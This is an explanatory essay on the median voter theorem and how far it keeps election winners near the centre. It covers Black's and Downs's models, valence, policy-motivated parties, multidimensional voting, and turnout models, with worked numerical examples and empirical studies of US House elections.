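# The median voter theorem and how far it limits extreme election outcomes

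## What the median voter theorem says and what it assumes

The median voter theorem concerns majority votes on a single question, such as how high taxes should be, where every opinion can be placed on a line from low to high. The median voter is the one with as many voters on one side as on the other. Under the theorem, the policy this voter likes best defeats any other in a majority vote. People also use the name for a claim about elections, that two candidates competing for these voters will both end up offering what the median voter wants.

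Duncan Black, a Scottish economist, proved the result about votes on policies in 1948. The claim about elections goes back to a remark in Harold Hotelling's *Stability in Competition* (1929), a paper mostly about where shops set up, and the economist Anthony Downs built it into a model of party politics in *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy* (1957). If both claims hold, a candidate far from the middle loses to any rival nearer to it, and anyone who wants an extreme policy has to win over the people in the middle first. Scholars have argued for decades about how well real elections match these predictions.

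### The policy line and the median voter

Each point on the policy line is one possible policy. The line may measure something with a natural scale, such as the legal school-leaving age, or it may run from far left to far right. A voter's ideal point is the policy she likes best. John Aldrich's essay *Duncan Black* (2023) defines her preferences as single-peaked if she likes policies less and less as they move away from that point in either direction. A graph of how much she likes each policy would then have a single peak.

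Single-peakedness is less restrictive than it may seem. A voter's liking for an option can fall quickly or slowly with distance from her ideal, and at different rates on each side. Someone whose ideal school-leaving age is 16 may find 15 much worse than 18. The condition does exclude a voter who ranks a middle option below options on both sides of it. For example, a parent may most want a lavishly funded state school but be willing to pay for a private one if she can't have it. She may then prefer very low school taxes to moderate ones, because moderate taxes would fund a school her children won't attend.

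The median voter is the one in the middle when all voters are lined up by ideal point. With an odd number of voters, n, she is number (n + 1)/2 in the line. Hindmoor, in *Anthony Downs and the Spatial Theory of Party Competition*, stresses that a median voter exists whatever the distribution of opinion. There is one whether most voters are near the centre or form two hostile camps with hardly anyone between them.

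### Black's theorem and its proof

Black considered a committee that must choose one of several motions and can vote on each against every other. He looked for the motion "which can defeat every other by at least a simple majority", as quoted from his paper in Charlotte Vlek's lecture slides *Duncan Black* (2009). His theorem is that if every member has single-peaked preferences, the median member's ideal point is that motion.

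The proof assumes an odd number of members, n, and compares the median ideal point, m, with any rival policy x. If x is to the left of m, every member whose ideal point is at m or to its right prefers m to x, because changing from x to m moves policy towards her ideal point without passing it. These members, including the median member, number at least (n + 1)/2, which is a majority, so m beats x. If x is to the right of m, the same argument applies to the members whose ideal points are at m or to its left. Hence m beats every alternative.

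The proof never compares two policies on opposite sides of a voter's ideal point, so the exact shape of anyone's preferences makes no difference. A committee with an even number of members has two middle members, and the most that can go wrong is a tie between their ideal points, which the chair has to break. Members also gain nothing by misrepresenting their views. If a member to the right of the median votes as if she were further right, the median stays where it was, and if she votes as if she were on the left, she can only move the outcome away from what she wants.

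Without single-peaked preferences, there may be no option that beats every other in a majority vote. Suppose three committee members are choosing between low, medium and high school spending. One ranks them low, medium, high. Another ranks them medium, high, low. The third is the parent described above, who ranks them high, low, medium. Low then beats medium, medium beats high, and high beats low, each by two votes to one, so whichever level the committee adopts, a majority would prefer another.

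Aldrich also assumes that any member can propose anything at any time and that the committee always votes between two options. The median position is then sure to be considered, if only because the median member will propose it.

### From committees to elections

Voters in an election cannot put forward proposals. They choose between the candidates' platforms, both of which could be far from the median. The claim about elections therefore requires an argument about how candidates choose their platforms.

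Hotelling considered two shops on a street with customers spread evenly along it. If one shop has already opened somewhere off-centre, the other does best to open right beside it, on the side where more of the street lies. He saw the same tendency to become alike in the Republicans and Democrats of his day, and wrote, "Any radical departure would lose many votes." The Democrats had once opposed protective tariffs but had moved almost to the Republican position. He thought this won over people in between, while committed free-traders would still prefer the Democrats to the Republicans. Hotelling did not mention a median voter or place parties on a scale. *On Hotelling's "Stability in Competition"* (d'Aspremont, Gabszewicz and Thisse, 1979) showed that his result for shops, which also compete on price, does not follow from his own model. The argument about votes does not depend on that result,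 because candidates charge no prices.

Downs supplied the scale, which he ran from 0 to 100, and a motive. Parties in his model choose their policies "strictly as a means of gaining votes", and want office for the income, prestige and power that go with it. If most voters cluster around the middle and the parties start at 25 and 75, both move to 50, since each step inwards gains more votes than it loses. Downs allowed that some voters at the edges might stay at home, and he did not let one party move past the other. Mellacher (2025), in *Recovering the Original Downs Model of Spatial Party Competition*, complains with some justification that the textbook "Hotelling–Downs model" leaves out both points. Most later arguments nonetheless start from the textbook version.

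Two candidates each pick a platform on the line. Every voter votes for the nearer platform, or tosses a coin if the two are equally near. (Voting by distance is a stronger condition than single-peakedness, because it requires a voter to dislike a step to the left of her ideal point exactly as much as an equal step to the right.) Voters to the left of the midpoint between the platforms therefore vote for the left-hand candidate, and voters to the right of it vote for the right-hand one. A majority is on the same side of the midpoint as the median voter, so the candidate nearer to her wins.

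If both candidates stand at the median, each has an even chance of winning. If one of them moves away, in either direction and by any amount, that candidate is certain to lose, because the other still holds the median, which beats every other position. Neither can gain by moving alone, which is what game theorists mean by an equilibrium.

No other pair of platforms has this property, because if at least one candidate is off the median, one of the two can gain by moving. A losing candidate can move to the median and at least tie. If the candidates are tied, the rival of a candidate who is off the median can move to the median and win outright. Miller (2004) spells out some consequences in *Party Competition for Votes*, a set of course notes: elections should be very close, the parties should often take turns in office without much change in policy, and voters should not greatly care who wins.

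### Seven voters on a scale from 0 to 10

Take seven voters with ideal points at 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7 and 8. The median voter is the one at 4. Candidate A stands at 4 as well, and candidate B stands off-centre at 7. The halfway point between them is 5.5, so A gets the voters at 1, 2, 3 and 4, B gets those at 6, 7 and 8, and A wins by four votes to three. While A stays at 4, B can try other platforms:

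| B's platform | Halfway point | Votes for A | Votes for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 6.5 | 5 | 2 |
| 7 | 5.5 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | none, same platform | even chance | even chance |
| 3 | 3.5 | 4 | 3 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 5 | 2 |

B gets the same number of votes at 5 as at 7, because the median voter still prefers A. B has an even chance only at 4. Once both candidates are there, the table shows that either one would lose by moving away, and would lose more heavily the further out they went.

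An extreme platform can still beat one that is farther from the median. If A stood at 1 and B at 8, A would win by four votes to three, because 1 is three steps from the median voter and 8 is four. The model limits how extreme a winner can be only because the loser can move toward the median. If B moved from 8 to 6, the halfway point would fall to 3.5 and B would win with the voters at 4, 6, 7 and 8.

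Suppose the most extreme voter moves from 8 to 10. The mean of the seven ideal points rises from about 4.4 to 4.7, but the median stays at 4 and every row of the table stays the same. A candidate who moved to the mean of 4.7 would lose by four votes to three against a rival at 4. A voter far out on one side affects the election only through which side of the median she is on, so she can shift the median only by crossing it. If the voter at 8 moved to 3 instead, the median would drop from 4 to 3.

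### The assumptions

The model rests on seven assumptions, and each does a particular job.

- Politics has one dimension. This puts all voters in a single order, so that there is a middle to find; as Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, point out, Black's conclusion does not carry over to candidates who differ in more than one dimension.
- There are two candidates. Nobody can enter on the outer side of a candidate who has moved inwards and take the voters left behind there.
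- Everyone votes. A candidate who moves to the middle keeps the supporters at the far end, because they have no third choice of staying at home.
- Voters know the platforms. Each can tell which candidate is nearer, so a candidate who drifts outwards loses votes for it.
- Candidates keep their promises. The winner carries out the platform, so voters have reason to judge by it, and the policy a country gets is the policy that won.
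- Candidates want only office. They have no convictions that would hold them back from the position with the best chance of winning.
- Each candidate has one platform for all. Nobody can stand at 2 in front of one audience and at 7 in front of another.

Grofman (2004), in *Downs and Two-Party Convergence*, divides the model more finely, into fifteen numbered assumptions. He also lists the assumptions that the candidates know where the median voter is, that voters look no further than the next election, and that the election has a single round, which rules out party primaries. He finds that dropping almost any one of the fifteen is likely to leave the candidates some distance apart. Downs himself assumed perfect knowledge only as a first step, and most of his 1957 book, *An Economic Theory of Democracy*, is about what happens without it.

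In each of the later disputes, one side rejects one of these assumptions. People who expect turnout to help extreme candidates win deny that everyone votes. People who worry about tailored campaign messages deny that each candidate offers all voters the same platform. People who think voters are too poorly informed to punish extremism deny that voters know the platforms.

The assumption that candidates care only about winning office is a reason to expect them to converge, but it isn't needed to show that the candidate nearer to the median voter wins. Two candidates with firm convictions may stay well apart, as real parties do (Hindmoor notes that parties never adopt their opponents' policies wholesale), and the nearer one will still win if the remaining assumptions hold. Parties that stand far apart are therefore good evidence against convergence, but they don't settle whether the more extreme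 of two candidates loses votes for being extreme.

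## The case that the median voter limits how extreme a winner can be

Rival candidates do not converge. In *Candidate Positioning in U.S. House Elections* (2001), Stephen Ansolabehere, James Snyder and Charles Stewart drew on a 1996 survey of candidates and more than a century of congressional voting records. They concluded that since the late 1800s congressional candidates have mostly taken their national party's positions and moderated very little to suit local opinion. Candidates adapted more to their districts between the 1940s and the 1970s, then less again in the 1980s and 1990s.

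The median voter limits how extreme a winner can be even if the candidates do not converge on the same position. To win, a candidate further from the median voter than the rival needs something to make up for the distance, such as a personal advantage or a campaign that changes minds. Parties may also take different positions because they care about policy and do not know exactly where the median voter is. In each case, simple algebra shows how much distance to expect.

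### What a non-policy advantage buys

A voter may back the candidate whose platform she likes less because he seems more competent, or because she has heard of him but not his rival. Political scientists call this non-policy advantage valence.

Put the median voter's ideal point at 0, and suppose that a policy costs her the square of its distance from 0, so that a policy twice as far away is four times as bad. Candidate A stands at distance a and the rival at distance b. Every voter values A's non-policy advantage at v. The median voter then prefers A if

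a² < b² + v.

The median voter still decides the election. If voters' losses grow with the square of their distance from a platform, how strongly a voter prefers A changes linearly with the voter's position. A's supporters therefore all lie on one side of a single cut-off, as they do when voters care only about platforms.

Suppose A has an advantage of v = 0.04, which equals the median voter's loss from a policy 0.2 away from her ideal. Against a rival at the median, A can win from up to 0.2 away. Against a rival at 0.5, A can win from up to about 0.54, because 0.54² is about 0.25 + 0.04. The same advantage therefore lets A stand 0.2 farther from the median than a centrist rival, but only 0.04 farther than a rival at 0.5. To win from 1 against a centrist, A would need an advantage of 1, which is 25 times the advantage needed to win from 0.2.

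Each extra step away from the median voter requires a larger advantage because the model squares losses. If the median voter's loss were proportional to distance, the condition for winning would be a < b + v, and an advantage of 0.04 would offset 0.04 of extra distance wherever the rival stood. Under either assumption, a candidate with a modest advantage can win only from modestly further out than the rival.

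Candidates can also buy an advantage. Hirsch (2022), in *Polarization and Campaign Spending in Elections*, models two candidates who care about both policy and office and who compete for the median voter with platforms and campaign money. Their platforms diverge, and spending rises with the distance between them, because they use the money to gain support for extreme platforms. Strong incumbents use their advantage to take more extreme platforms. In this model, money lets candidates move further from the median, but only by winning over the median voter. As a rough guide, the formula above implies that a candidate facing a centrist rival needs five times as much extra advantage to take a small step outwards from 0.5 as to take the same step from 0.1.

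For most voters, a candidate's biggest advantage is probably the party label. Highton and Stone (2021), in *Reconciling Candidate Extremism and Spatial Voting*, analysed how 11,468 Democrats and Republicans voted in the 2010 House elections, placing voters and candidates on the same seven-point scale from very liberal to very conservative. In their first estimates, which give the distance to each candidate equal weight, party loyalty counts for as much as four points of distance. In a race without an incumbent, a Democratic voter would keep backing the Democratic candidate until he was about four points further from her than the Republican was. Some of that loyalty surely reflects agreement on policy that a single scale misses, so four points overstates the part unrelated to policy.

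Highton and Stone then let the two distances have different weights. Distance from the other party's candidate had a weight of 0.79. Distance from the candidate of the voter's own party had a weight of only 0.11, too small to distinguish from zero. Among 61,541 voters in Senate elections from 2010 to 2014, the weights were 0.73 and 0.16. Partisans in both samples punished extremism mainly in the opposing candidate.

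A candidate whose party outnumbers the other in a district can therefore take extreme positions and keep a majority. In an evenly divided district, the same candidate depends on independents and the other party's voters, who do care how extreme he is. Consistent with this, Highton and Stone find that House candidates are more moderate, relative to their own partisans, where their party's lead is smaller. This substantially weakens the case for the limit, because one party has a comfortable lead in most House districts.

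### Winning over the voters in between

Suppose next that neither candidate has an advantage and that voters' ideal points follow a normal distribution centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, so about two thirds of voters are within 1 of the middle. One candidate stands at +0.6 and the other at −0.2. The midpoint between them is 0.2, and the roughly 42% of voters to the right of it are closer to the candidate at +0.6. To tie, that candidate must win over about 8% of all voters, or roughly one in seven of the rival's supporters.

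The number depends heavily on where the two stand:

| Candidate | Rival | Halfway point | Candidate's share | Voters to win over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −0.6 | 0 | 50% | none |
| 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.1 | 46% | 4% |
| 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 42% | 8% |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 | 38% | 12% |
| 1.0 | −0.2 | 0.4 | 34% | 16% |
| 2.0 | −0.2 | 0.9 | 18% | 32% |

The candidate at 0.6 facing a rival at −0.2 can most easily win over the voters between 0 and 0.2, who prefer the rival by the smallest margin. This makes persuasion more plausible than it looks from the raw percentage, but the rival is campaigning for the same voters.

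If every voter values the candidate's non-policy advantage from the earlier example at 0.04, the cut-off moves from 0.2 to 0.175 and the candidate gains about one percentage point. If the platforms had been 0.2 apart, at 0.2 and 0, the same advantage would have gained the candidate four points, enough for a tie. In general, the cut-off moves by the value of the advantage, v, divided by twice the gap between the platforms, so personal qualities matter more when the platforms are close together.

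This gives a stronger candidate a reason to take a position close to the weaker one's, and the weaker one a reason to keep away. *It Takes Two to Tango* (Schönenberger 2024) describes a family of models with this pattern, in which the weak candidate ends up at the extremes. Hirsch's strong incumbents move outwards instead, because they want extreme policies and are strong enough to pursue them. The algebra alone doesn't show which pattern is more common. However, a weak candidate who takes an extreme position mostly loses, while a strong one who does so may win.

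Persuasion might also change what voters want. If a campaign moved everyone's ideal point 0.2 to the right, the candidate at 0.6 would be as far from the new median as the rival at −0.2, and the two would tie. The theorem allows this because it limits only how far a winner can be from the median voter's position on election day. A movement that spends twenty years changing opinion can therefore win with a platform that would once have been hopeless.

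### Parties with convictions

Donald Wittman (1983) and Randall Calvert (1985) studied parties that care about policy as well as winning. If both parties know exactly where the median voter is, the one further from the median loses and gets its rival's policy. It does better by moving slightly closer to the median than its rival. The rival has the same incentive, so both end up at the median. They stay apart only if they are unsure where the median is, because a party slightly further from it than its rival may then still win.

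A simple case shows how far apart. Let the median voter's ideal point be equally likely to lie anywhere between −w and w, with w less than 1. The left party's ideal policy is −1 and the right party's is +1. Each party's loss grows in proportion to the distance between its ideal and the winner's policy. Call the platforms L and R. The right party wins if the median lies to the right of the halfway point, which has the probability

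P = 1/2 − (L + R)/4w.

Now let the right party move outwards by a small amount d. If it wins, policy is better by d, so the expected gain is P times d. But the halfway point moves out by d/2, which cuts the party's chance of winning by d/4w, and every lost win costs it the distance between the platforms, R − L. The party stops moving where gain and loss are equal:

P = (R − L)/4w.

If we replace P with the expression above, L cancels out, leaving R = w. The same steps for the left party give L = −w. The gap between the platforms is 2w, the width of the range where the median might lie. The winner is never more than w from the actual median voter, and is w/2 away on average.

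Parties that dislike risk stay closer to the center. If their losses grow with the square of distance rather than in proportion to it, their platforms lie w/(1 + w) from the center on either side. When w is 0.5, that distance is 0.33 instead of 0.5.

Uncertainty about the median is probably not large enough to explain the distance between real parties. On the bell curve used above, a party that might be wrong by up to four percentage points about how many voters are on its side of a given position has a w of about 0.1, so it should stand at about 0.1. Highton and Stone start from evidence that many American candidates are more extreme than their own supporters, and the middle voter of the right half of that curve is at 0.67. The model puts a platform there only if the party thinks the median voter could be as far right as someone who is actually to the right of three quarters of the electorate.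 No party with access to polls is that uncertain, so most of the distance must have other causes.

The desire for office brings the platforms closer still. *When Is the Median Voter Paradigm a Reasonable Guide for Policy Choices* (Cukierman and Spiegel, 2003) assumes that each party's leader has no policy views. A winning leader gains the value of office, h, but loses some of that value for every step between his platform and his party's ideal, because his supporters help him less. Suppose the median voter's position is equally likely to lie anywhere between −1 and 1, and the parties' ideals are −0.5 and 0.5. The leaders' best platforms are then −0.3 and 0.3 when h is 2.2, and both are 0 when h is 2.5 or more.

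Cukierman and Spiegel find that the median voter's ideal predicts average policy well when leaders care enough about office, when the parties' ideals are not too far apart, or when the system is symmetric. Symmetry gives little assurance against extreme outcomes, because policies that alternate between −0.3 and 0.3 from term to term average 0 without ever being 0.

### When both candidates are far out

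Each of these calculations depends on the rival's position. The condition a² < b² + v doesn't limit a if b can also grow, which is why a candidate at 1 beat one at 8 in the seven-voter example.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, asks why the two parties don't collude to both be extreme. Suppose Democrats want more money for schools, Republicans want more for the military, and the median voter wants neither. Each party has an even chance of winning whether both stay moderate or both pursue their unpopular goals, but if both pursue them, the winner gets more of what it wants. His tentative answer is that the parties never trust each other enough. Each worries that the other will move back toward the median voter. When one party nominates someone extreme, the other uses the advantage partly to improve its chance of winning and partly to be more extreme itself.

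The model of parties with convictions supports that answer. Take w = 0.2, so that the parties should stand at −0.2 and 0.2, and suppose the left party moves to −1. The right party's best choice is then 0.6, the furthest out it can stand and still be certain to win. The left party's extremism has therefore moved the right party 0.4 further from the median voter. But the left party's best reply to 0.6 is to return to −0.2, where it would be certain to win, and the right party then has to return to 0.2, so the parties won't both stay extreme if either tries to win.

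It is less clear how long that takes in real politics. Alexander notes how long the Republicans went without control of Congress after 1955, and doubts that anyone wins a party's nomination by proposing to move towards its opponents. He also finds that the popular-vote margin in recent presidential elections averaged only 3.5 percentage points, or 2.6 after adjusting for the Republican advantage in the Electoral College, and takes this as a hint that the parties keep equally far from the middle. This is weak evidence, because the average covers only a handful of elections and results would also be close if two similar-sized blocs of loyal voters ignored platforms altogether. A small margin also doesn't show whether the candidates are both centrists or both extremists.

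In *Polarization and Electoral Balance*, Mattozzi and Levine model politicians who set platforms while they and their grassroots supporters put effort into the campaign. The two parties are equally likely to win even though one politician wants office more, and the more that politician wants it, the further apart the platforms are. In the textbook model, the desire for office brings candidates together, so the opposite result here depends on the role of campaign effort.

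A third candidate could in principle turn the relative limit into an absolute one. With the bell curve of voters and parties at −1 and 1, a newcomer at 0 is the nearest candidate for everyone between −0.5 and 0.5, and wins with 38% of the vote to each party's 31%. The parties are safe from such a newcomer only if both stand within about 0.86 of the middle. In practice, voters are reluctant to vote for a newcomer they expect to lose, and Schönenberger notes that third candidates have little prospect of winning a seat in the US House.

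The best evidence on how politicians respond to an extreme opponent is Schönenberger's study of 490 House races between 1982 and 2018 in which an incumbent sought re-election and the other party had a contested primary. He estimated the primary candidates' positions from their donors, so a challenger whose donors usually gave to conservative members of Congress counted as conservative. He classed the more conservative of the top two Republicans, or the more liberal of the top two Democrats, as the extremist. He then compared incumbents in races where the opposing party had narrowly nominated the extremist with incumbents in races where it had narrowly rejected one. Luck largely decides such close primaries, so the two groups of incumbents should be alike in other respects.

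Incumbents who faced an extremist became more moderate. Their voting record moved towards the other party by a quarter of a standard deviation between the opposing party's primary and the general election, compared with incumbents who faced a moderate. Schönenberger equates that with the typical distance between a member of the House and the median member of the same party. Incumbents who faced an extremist were also 6 to 8% more likely to break with their party on votes that divided the two parties. Only incumbents running again in competitive seats reacted, which suggests that they became more moderate to win votes.

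This contradicts Alexander's guess that an extreme rival lets a party be extreme too. It also doesn't fit the textbook model, in which a moderate challenger should move the incumbent towards the centre. Schönenberger's favoured explanation is that an incumbent facing an extremist can win voters in the middle, while one facing a moderate has to keep some distance to hold on to core supporters. The donor-based estimates of candidates' positions are rough, and the sample covers only districts where the other party had a real contest. Still, the finding is good news for the median voter, because when one party nominates an extremist, the opponent often moves towards the centre.

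### Promises that may not bind

The argument so far depends on winners doing what they promised. Alberto Alesina argued in 1988 that they may have no reason to. A party that cares about policy can promise moderation, win, and then do what it prefers. Voters expect this and ignore the promise, so the party gains nothing by making it. The two parties then run on the policies they actually prefer, however far apart, and the election only decides which party's policies are carried out.

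The result changes if the same parties face each other repeatedly. A party that breaks its word loses its reputation, and the fear of this can keep it moderate if it cares enough about future elections. But Alesina showed that the parties may still not compromise at all in the repeated game, because a party has no reputation to protect if nobody expects it to keep a moderate promise.

In *Do Voters Affect or Elect Policies?*, Lee, Moretti and Butler (2004) test whether parties in US House elections compromise to win votes or follow their own preferences. If parties compromise, one that becomes stronger in a district can concede less, so both candidates there should move toward its preferred policies. If parties follow their own preferences, a change in strength should affect who wins but not the positions the candidates take.

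Strong parties differ from weak ones in many ways, so Lee and colleagues needed cases where something close to chance decided which party was stronger. They used the 915 House races between 1946 and 1995 in which the Democrat got between 48 and 52% of the vote. Districts where a Democrat barely won should resemble districts where one barely lost, except that two years later the Democrats have the benefits of holding the seat in the first group and the Republicans have them in the second. Lee and colleagues measured how House members voted with the 0 to 100 score that Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal pressure group, gives each member based on about twenty important votes in each Congress.

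Members elected from districts that a Democrat had barely won in the previous election scored 21.2 points higher (more liberal) than members from districts that a Democrat had barely lost. Part of this gap arises because Democrats still held more of the districts they had barely won. A narrow win raised the party's chance of winning the next election by 48 percentage points, and Democrats scored 47.6 points higher than Republicans from similar districts. Multiplying these gives 22.84 points, slightly more than the whole gap, so none of it is left to be explained by candidates adjusting their positions to their chances of winning.

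The result held in each decade examined. It also held for a score based on all roll-call votes, for the share of votes in which a member sided with the Democratic leader, and for ratings by a wide range of interest groups. In the Congress before the narrow race, scores did not differ detectably between the two groups of districts, as one would expect if chance had decided the race.

This result is a serious challenge to the claim that the median voter limits how extreme a winner can be. She can still reject the worse of two candidates, but she has no influence on what either of them stands for. If the nominees' real preferences are at −1 and 1, she gets a policy of −1 or 1, so how extreme the winner can be depends on whom the parties nominate.

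However, the test detects only candidates who change position because their party became stronger in their own district. If a party moderated its national programme to win the median voter and made every candidate follow it, a comparison between districts would not show the change. This is a realistic possibility, because Ansolabehere, Snyder and Stewart found that candidates follow the national line closely.

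Schönenberger found that incumbents did respond to electoral pressure, which he presents as directly contradicting Lee and colleagues. The two results may be compatible, because he measured votes in the last four months before an election and they measured votes in the Congress that followed one. Incumbents who moderated for the campaign and moved back afterwards would produce both results. Alesina predicted this behavior, but neither study tested for it.

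The evidence also depends on how positions are measured. Meisels (2026), in *Candidate Positions, Responsiveness, and Returns to Extremism*, measured candidates' positions from their campaign platforms, including those from 2022 and 2024. Candidates respond to their districts on this measure but not on the older ones. However, platforms only state what candidates promise, while Lee and colleagues studied what members did in office. Candidates who write moderate platforms in moderate districts show that they think voters care, but Alesina raised the question of whether they would vote accordingly once elected.

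### More than one dimension

The theorem also assumes that all political positions fit on a single line. With two issues, usually no platform beats every other, and majority preferences can form a cycle in which each platform loses to another. Suppose three voters care about school spending and defence spending, each on a scale from 0 to 10. Ann's ideal is (0, 0), the minimum of both. Ben's is (10, 0) and Carol's is (5, 9). Each voter prefers the platform nearest to their ideal. The table gives the distance from each voter to four platforms.

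| Platform | Ann | Ben | Carol |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 3) | 5.8 | 5.8 | 6.0 |
| (5, 1) | 5.1 | 5.1 | 8.0 |
| (2.5, 4) | 4.7 | 8.5 | 5.6 |
| (10, 8) | 12.8 | 8.0 | 5.1 |

Each platform beats the one above it by two votes to one. In three rounds of voting, the group moves from a compromise in the middle, at (5, 3), to (10, 8), which has more school spending than Ann or Carol wants and far more defence spending than Ann or Ben wants. The compromise then beats (10, 8), so the cycle can start again.

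Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that this is the normal case. Unless the voters' ideals are balanced in a very special way, a chain of majority votes can lead from any point to any other, however remote. People often call this result the chaos theorem. If it described elections, there would be no median voter to limit how extreme a winner could be.

The standard reply is that candidates would not choose just any platform. One platform covers another if it beats that platform and also beats everything that platform can beat. In the example, (6.6, 6.1) covers (10, 8) because it is closer to all three voters, so any rival that loses to (10, 8) also loses to (6.6, 6.1). A candidate at (10, 8) could move to (6.6, 6.1) and do at least as well against every opponent, so a sensible candidate would never stay at (10, 8). The political scientist Nicholas Miller proposed the uncovered set in 1980. It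 consists of the platforms that no other platform covers, and candidates who compare their options carefully should stay inside it.

McKelvey showed in 1986 that the uncovered set cannot stretch far from the centre. His bound uses the yolk, the smallest circle that touches or crosses every line with no more than half the voters strictly on either side. The uncovered set lies within four times the yolk's radius of the yolk's centre. If all the lines meet at one point, the yolk and the uncovered set both shrink to that point, which is the many-issue version of the median voter's ideal.

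The result is useless for Ann, Ben and Carol, because their yolk has a radius of about 2.9 and a circle four times as wide contains the whole triangle between them. In a large electorate whose opinions are spread fairly evenly, the yolk is usually small, so the bound is informative. But the guarantee depends on candidates looking ahead, and a party that cares more about its programme than about winning may still choose a covered platform.

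Real parties do not behave as if majority rule were chaotic. Grofman points to a collection of party manifestos from many countries, in which each party mostly keeps to its own area over time rather than wandering randomly or converging on the centre. In the United States, the problem of chaotic majority rule may not arise, since Cukierman and Spiegel cite strong evidence that a single dimension is a reasonable simplification of politics there.

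## The case that turnout weakens the limit

The textbook model assumes that everyone votes, so a candidate who moves towards the median voter keeps her supporters at the far end. Downs was less sure that she would keep them. Valasek (2012), in *Turnout and Policy*, quotes his view that "the refusal of extremist voters to support either party if both become alike" could keep two parties apart.

Abstention could weaken the limit by giving both candidates a reason to stay away from the median voter's position, or by letting the candidate further from that position win. Some of the best-known models produce the first effect but not the second.

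### Indifference and alienation

A citizen abstains out of indifference if the candidates seem too alike for the choice to be worth a trip to the polls, and out of alienation if even the nearer candidate is too far from her views. Indifference removes people who are about midway between the platforms, or everyone if the platforms are identical. Alienation removes people who are far from both platforms, usually those at the ends of the political spectrum.

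Take the seven voters at 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7 and 8 again, with candidate A at the median, 4, and candidate B at 7. If everyone votes, A wins four votes to three. Now suppose people vote only if one candidate is at least two steps closer to them than the other. The voter at 6 is two steps from A and one step from B, so she stays home and A wins four votes to two.

Suppose instead that people refuse to vote for anyone more than two steps away. A is three steps from the voter at 1, who stays at home, and the result is a 3–3 tie. If A moves out to 3, that voter returns and A wins 4–3. A platform at 3 even beats one at the median, because the voters at 1, 2 and 3 choose it, those at 4 and 6 prefer the median platform, and those at 7 and 8 find both too far away. So alienation can overturn the theorem's central result, that the median position beats every other. The winning platform is still the ideal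 point of the middle person among the five who vote, but which five vote depends on the platforms.

### Voters with a cost of voting

Wolf and Meir (2026), in *Costly Voting in the Hotelling–Downs Model*, work out where candidates stand if voting takes time and trouble. In their benchmark, citizens' ideal points are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Each citizen's cost of voting is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, whatever her ideal point. She votes for the nearer of the two candidates if the difference between her distances to them exceeds her cost. Each candidate wants as many votes as possible.

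Put candidate 1 at c1 and candidate 2 further right at c2, and let D be the distance between them. Every citizen to the left of c1 is closer to candidate 1 by exactly D, so a share D of them vote. They make up c1 of the electorate and supply c1·D votes. Between c1 and the halfway point, the difference falls steadily from D to 0, so half of D vote on average. That stretch has length D/2 and supplies D²/4 votes. Candidate 1's total is

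V1 = c1·D + D²/4.

If candidate 1 moves inwards by a small amount d, D shrinks by d. The first term grows by (D − c1)d and the second shrinks by (D/2)d, so the total changes by (D/2 − c1)d. Candidate 1's votes are therefore highest where c1 = D/2. The same steps for candidate 2 give 1 − c2 = D/2. The distances c1, D and 1 − c2 add up to 1, so 2D = 1 and D = 1/2. The candidates stand at 1/4 and 3/4. Each gets 1/8 + 1/16 = 3/16 of the electorate, and turnout is 3/8.

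The median is not stable here. If both candidates stood at 1/2, nobody would vote, and either could gain votes by stepping away.

At 1/4, candidate 1 has as many citizens behind her as between her and the halfway point. A small step outwards makes the election matter more to those behind her and less to those in front, so she gains as many votes as she loses. Wolf and Meir prove that when costs are spread evenly, this balance holds in every equilibrium, whatever the distribution of opinion. On the bell curve of the previous section, the candidates therefore stand 0.67 either side of the centre, even though they know exactly where the median voter is and have no convictions.

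### Responsive turnout, not low turnout

In this model, low turnout does not by itself drive candidates apart. If half of all citizens never voted, whatever the platforms were, each candidate would get half as many votes at every position, and the best positions would be the same as before.

The distance between the platforms depends on how strongly turnout responds to the stakes. Let e be the percentage by which turnout among a candidate's supporters rises when that distance grows by 1%. If citizens are spread evenly, Wolf and Meir's equilibrium condition implies that the platforms are e/(1 + e) apart. The table gives four cases.

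| Share who vote if the candidates differ by t | e at equilibrium | Distance between platforms | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| √t | 0.5 | 0.33 | 51% |
| t − t²/2 | 0.73 | 0.42 | 27% |
| t (the benchmark) | 1 | 0.50 | 38% |
| t² | 2 | 0.67 | 25% |

In the second row, turnout is well below the benchmark but the candidates are closer together, because half the citizens never vote and the rest are fairly committed to voting. Candidates move away from the centre to motivate supporters who might not vote, and they have no reason to move towards supporters who always do.

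Wolf and Meir add alienation by raising each citizen's cost of voting in proportion to her distance from the nearer candidate. If the cost rises by that distance, the platforms move out to 0.2 and 0.8 and turnout falls to 32%. If it rises by four times the distance, they move to 0.125 and 0.875. The supporters furthest out are now the first to abstain, so a candidate gains by moving toward them. Wolf and Meir prove this only for citizens spread evenly along the line. For an electorate bunched tightly around the centre, they calculate that raising the cost from two to four times the distance widens the gap between the platforms only from 0.24 to 0.25.

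### Winning votes or winning the election

When everyone votes, a candidate who gains a vote takes it from the rival, so maximising votes also maximises the lead. When some people abstain, the two goals differ. Wolf and Meir suggest that the vote total matters where it brings public funding or a proportional share of seats. A candidate for a single office needs only more votes than the rival.

Candidate 2's total in the benchmark is (1 − c2)D + D²/4. Subtracting it from candidate 1's total leaves D(c1 + c2 − 1), which is the same as

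V1 − V2 = (c2 − 1/2)² − (c1 − 1/2)².

Candidate 1's lead is the difference between the squares of the two candidates' distances from the median voter. The nearer candidate always wins, and the best position is 1/2 wherever the rival stands. With the rival at 0.75, the votes as a share of all citizens are:

| Candidate 1's position | Votes for candidate 1 | Votes for the rival | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
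| 0.15 | 18.0% | 24.0% | −6.0 |
| 0.25 | 18.8% | 18.8% | 0 |
| 0.40 | 17.1% | 11.8% | +5.3 |
| 0.50 | 14.1% | 7.8% | +6.3 |
| 0.60 | 9.6% | 4.3% | +5.3 |

If candidate 1 moves from 0.25 to the median, she loses a quarter of her votes, while her rival loses more than half of his. Wolf and Meir prove that without alienation, candidates who maximise their lead both settle at the median, for practically any distribution of opinions and voting costs. So the cost of voting can explain why parties that maximise their own votes take different positions, but it does not help an extreme candidate win.

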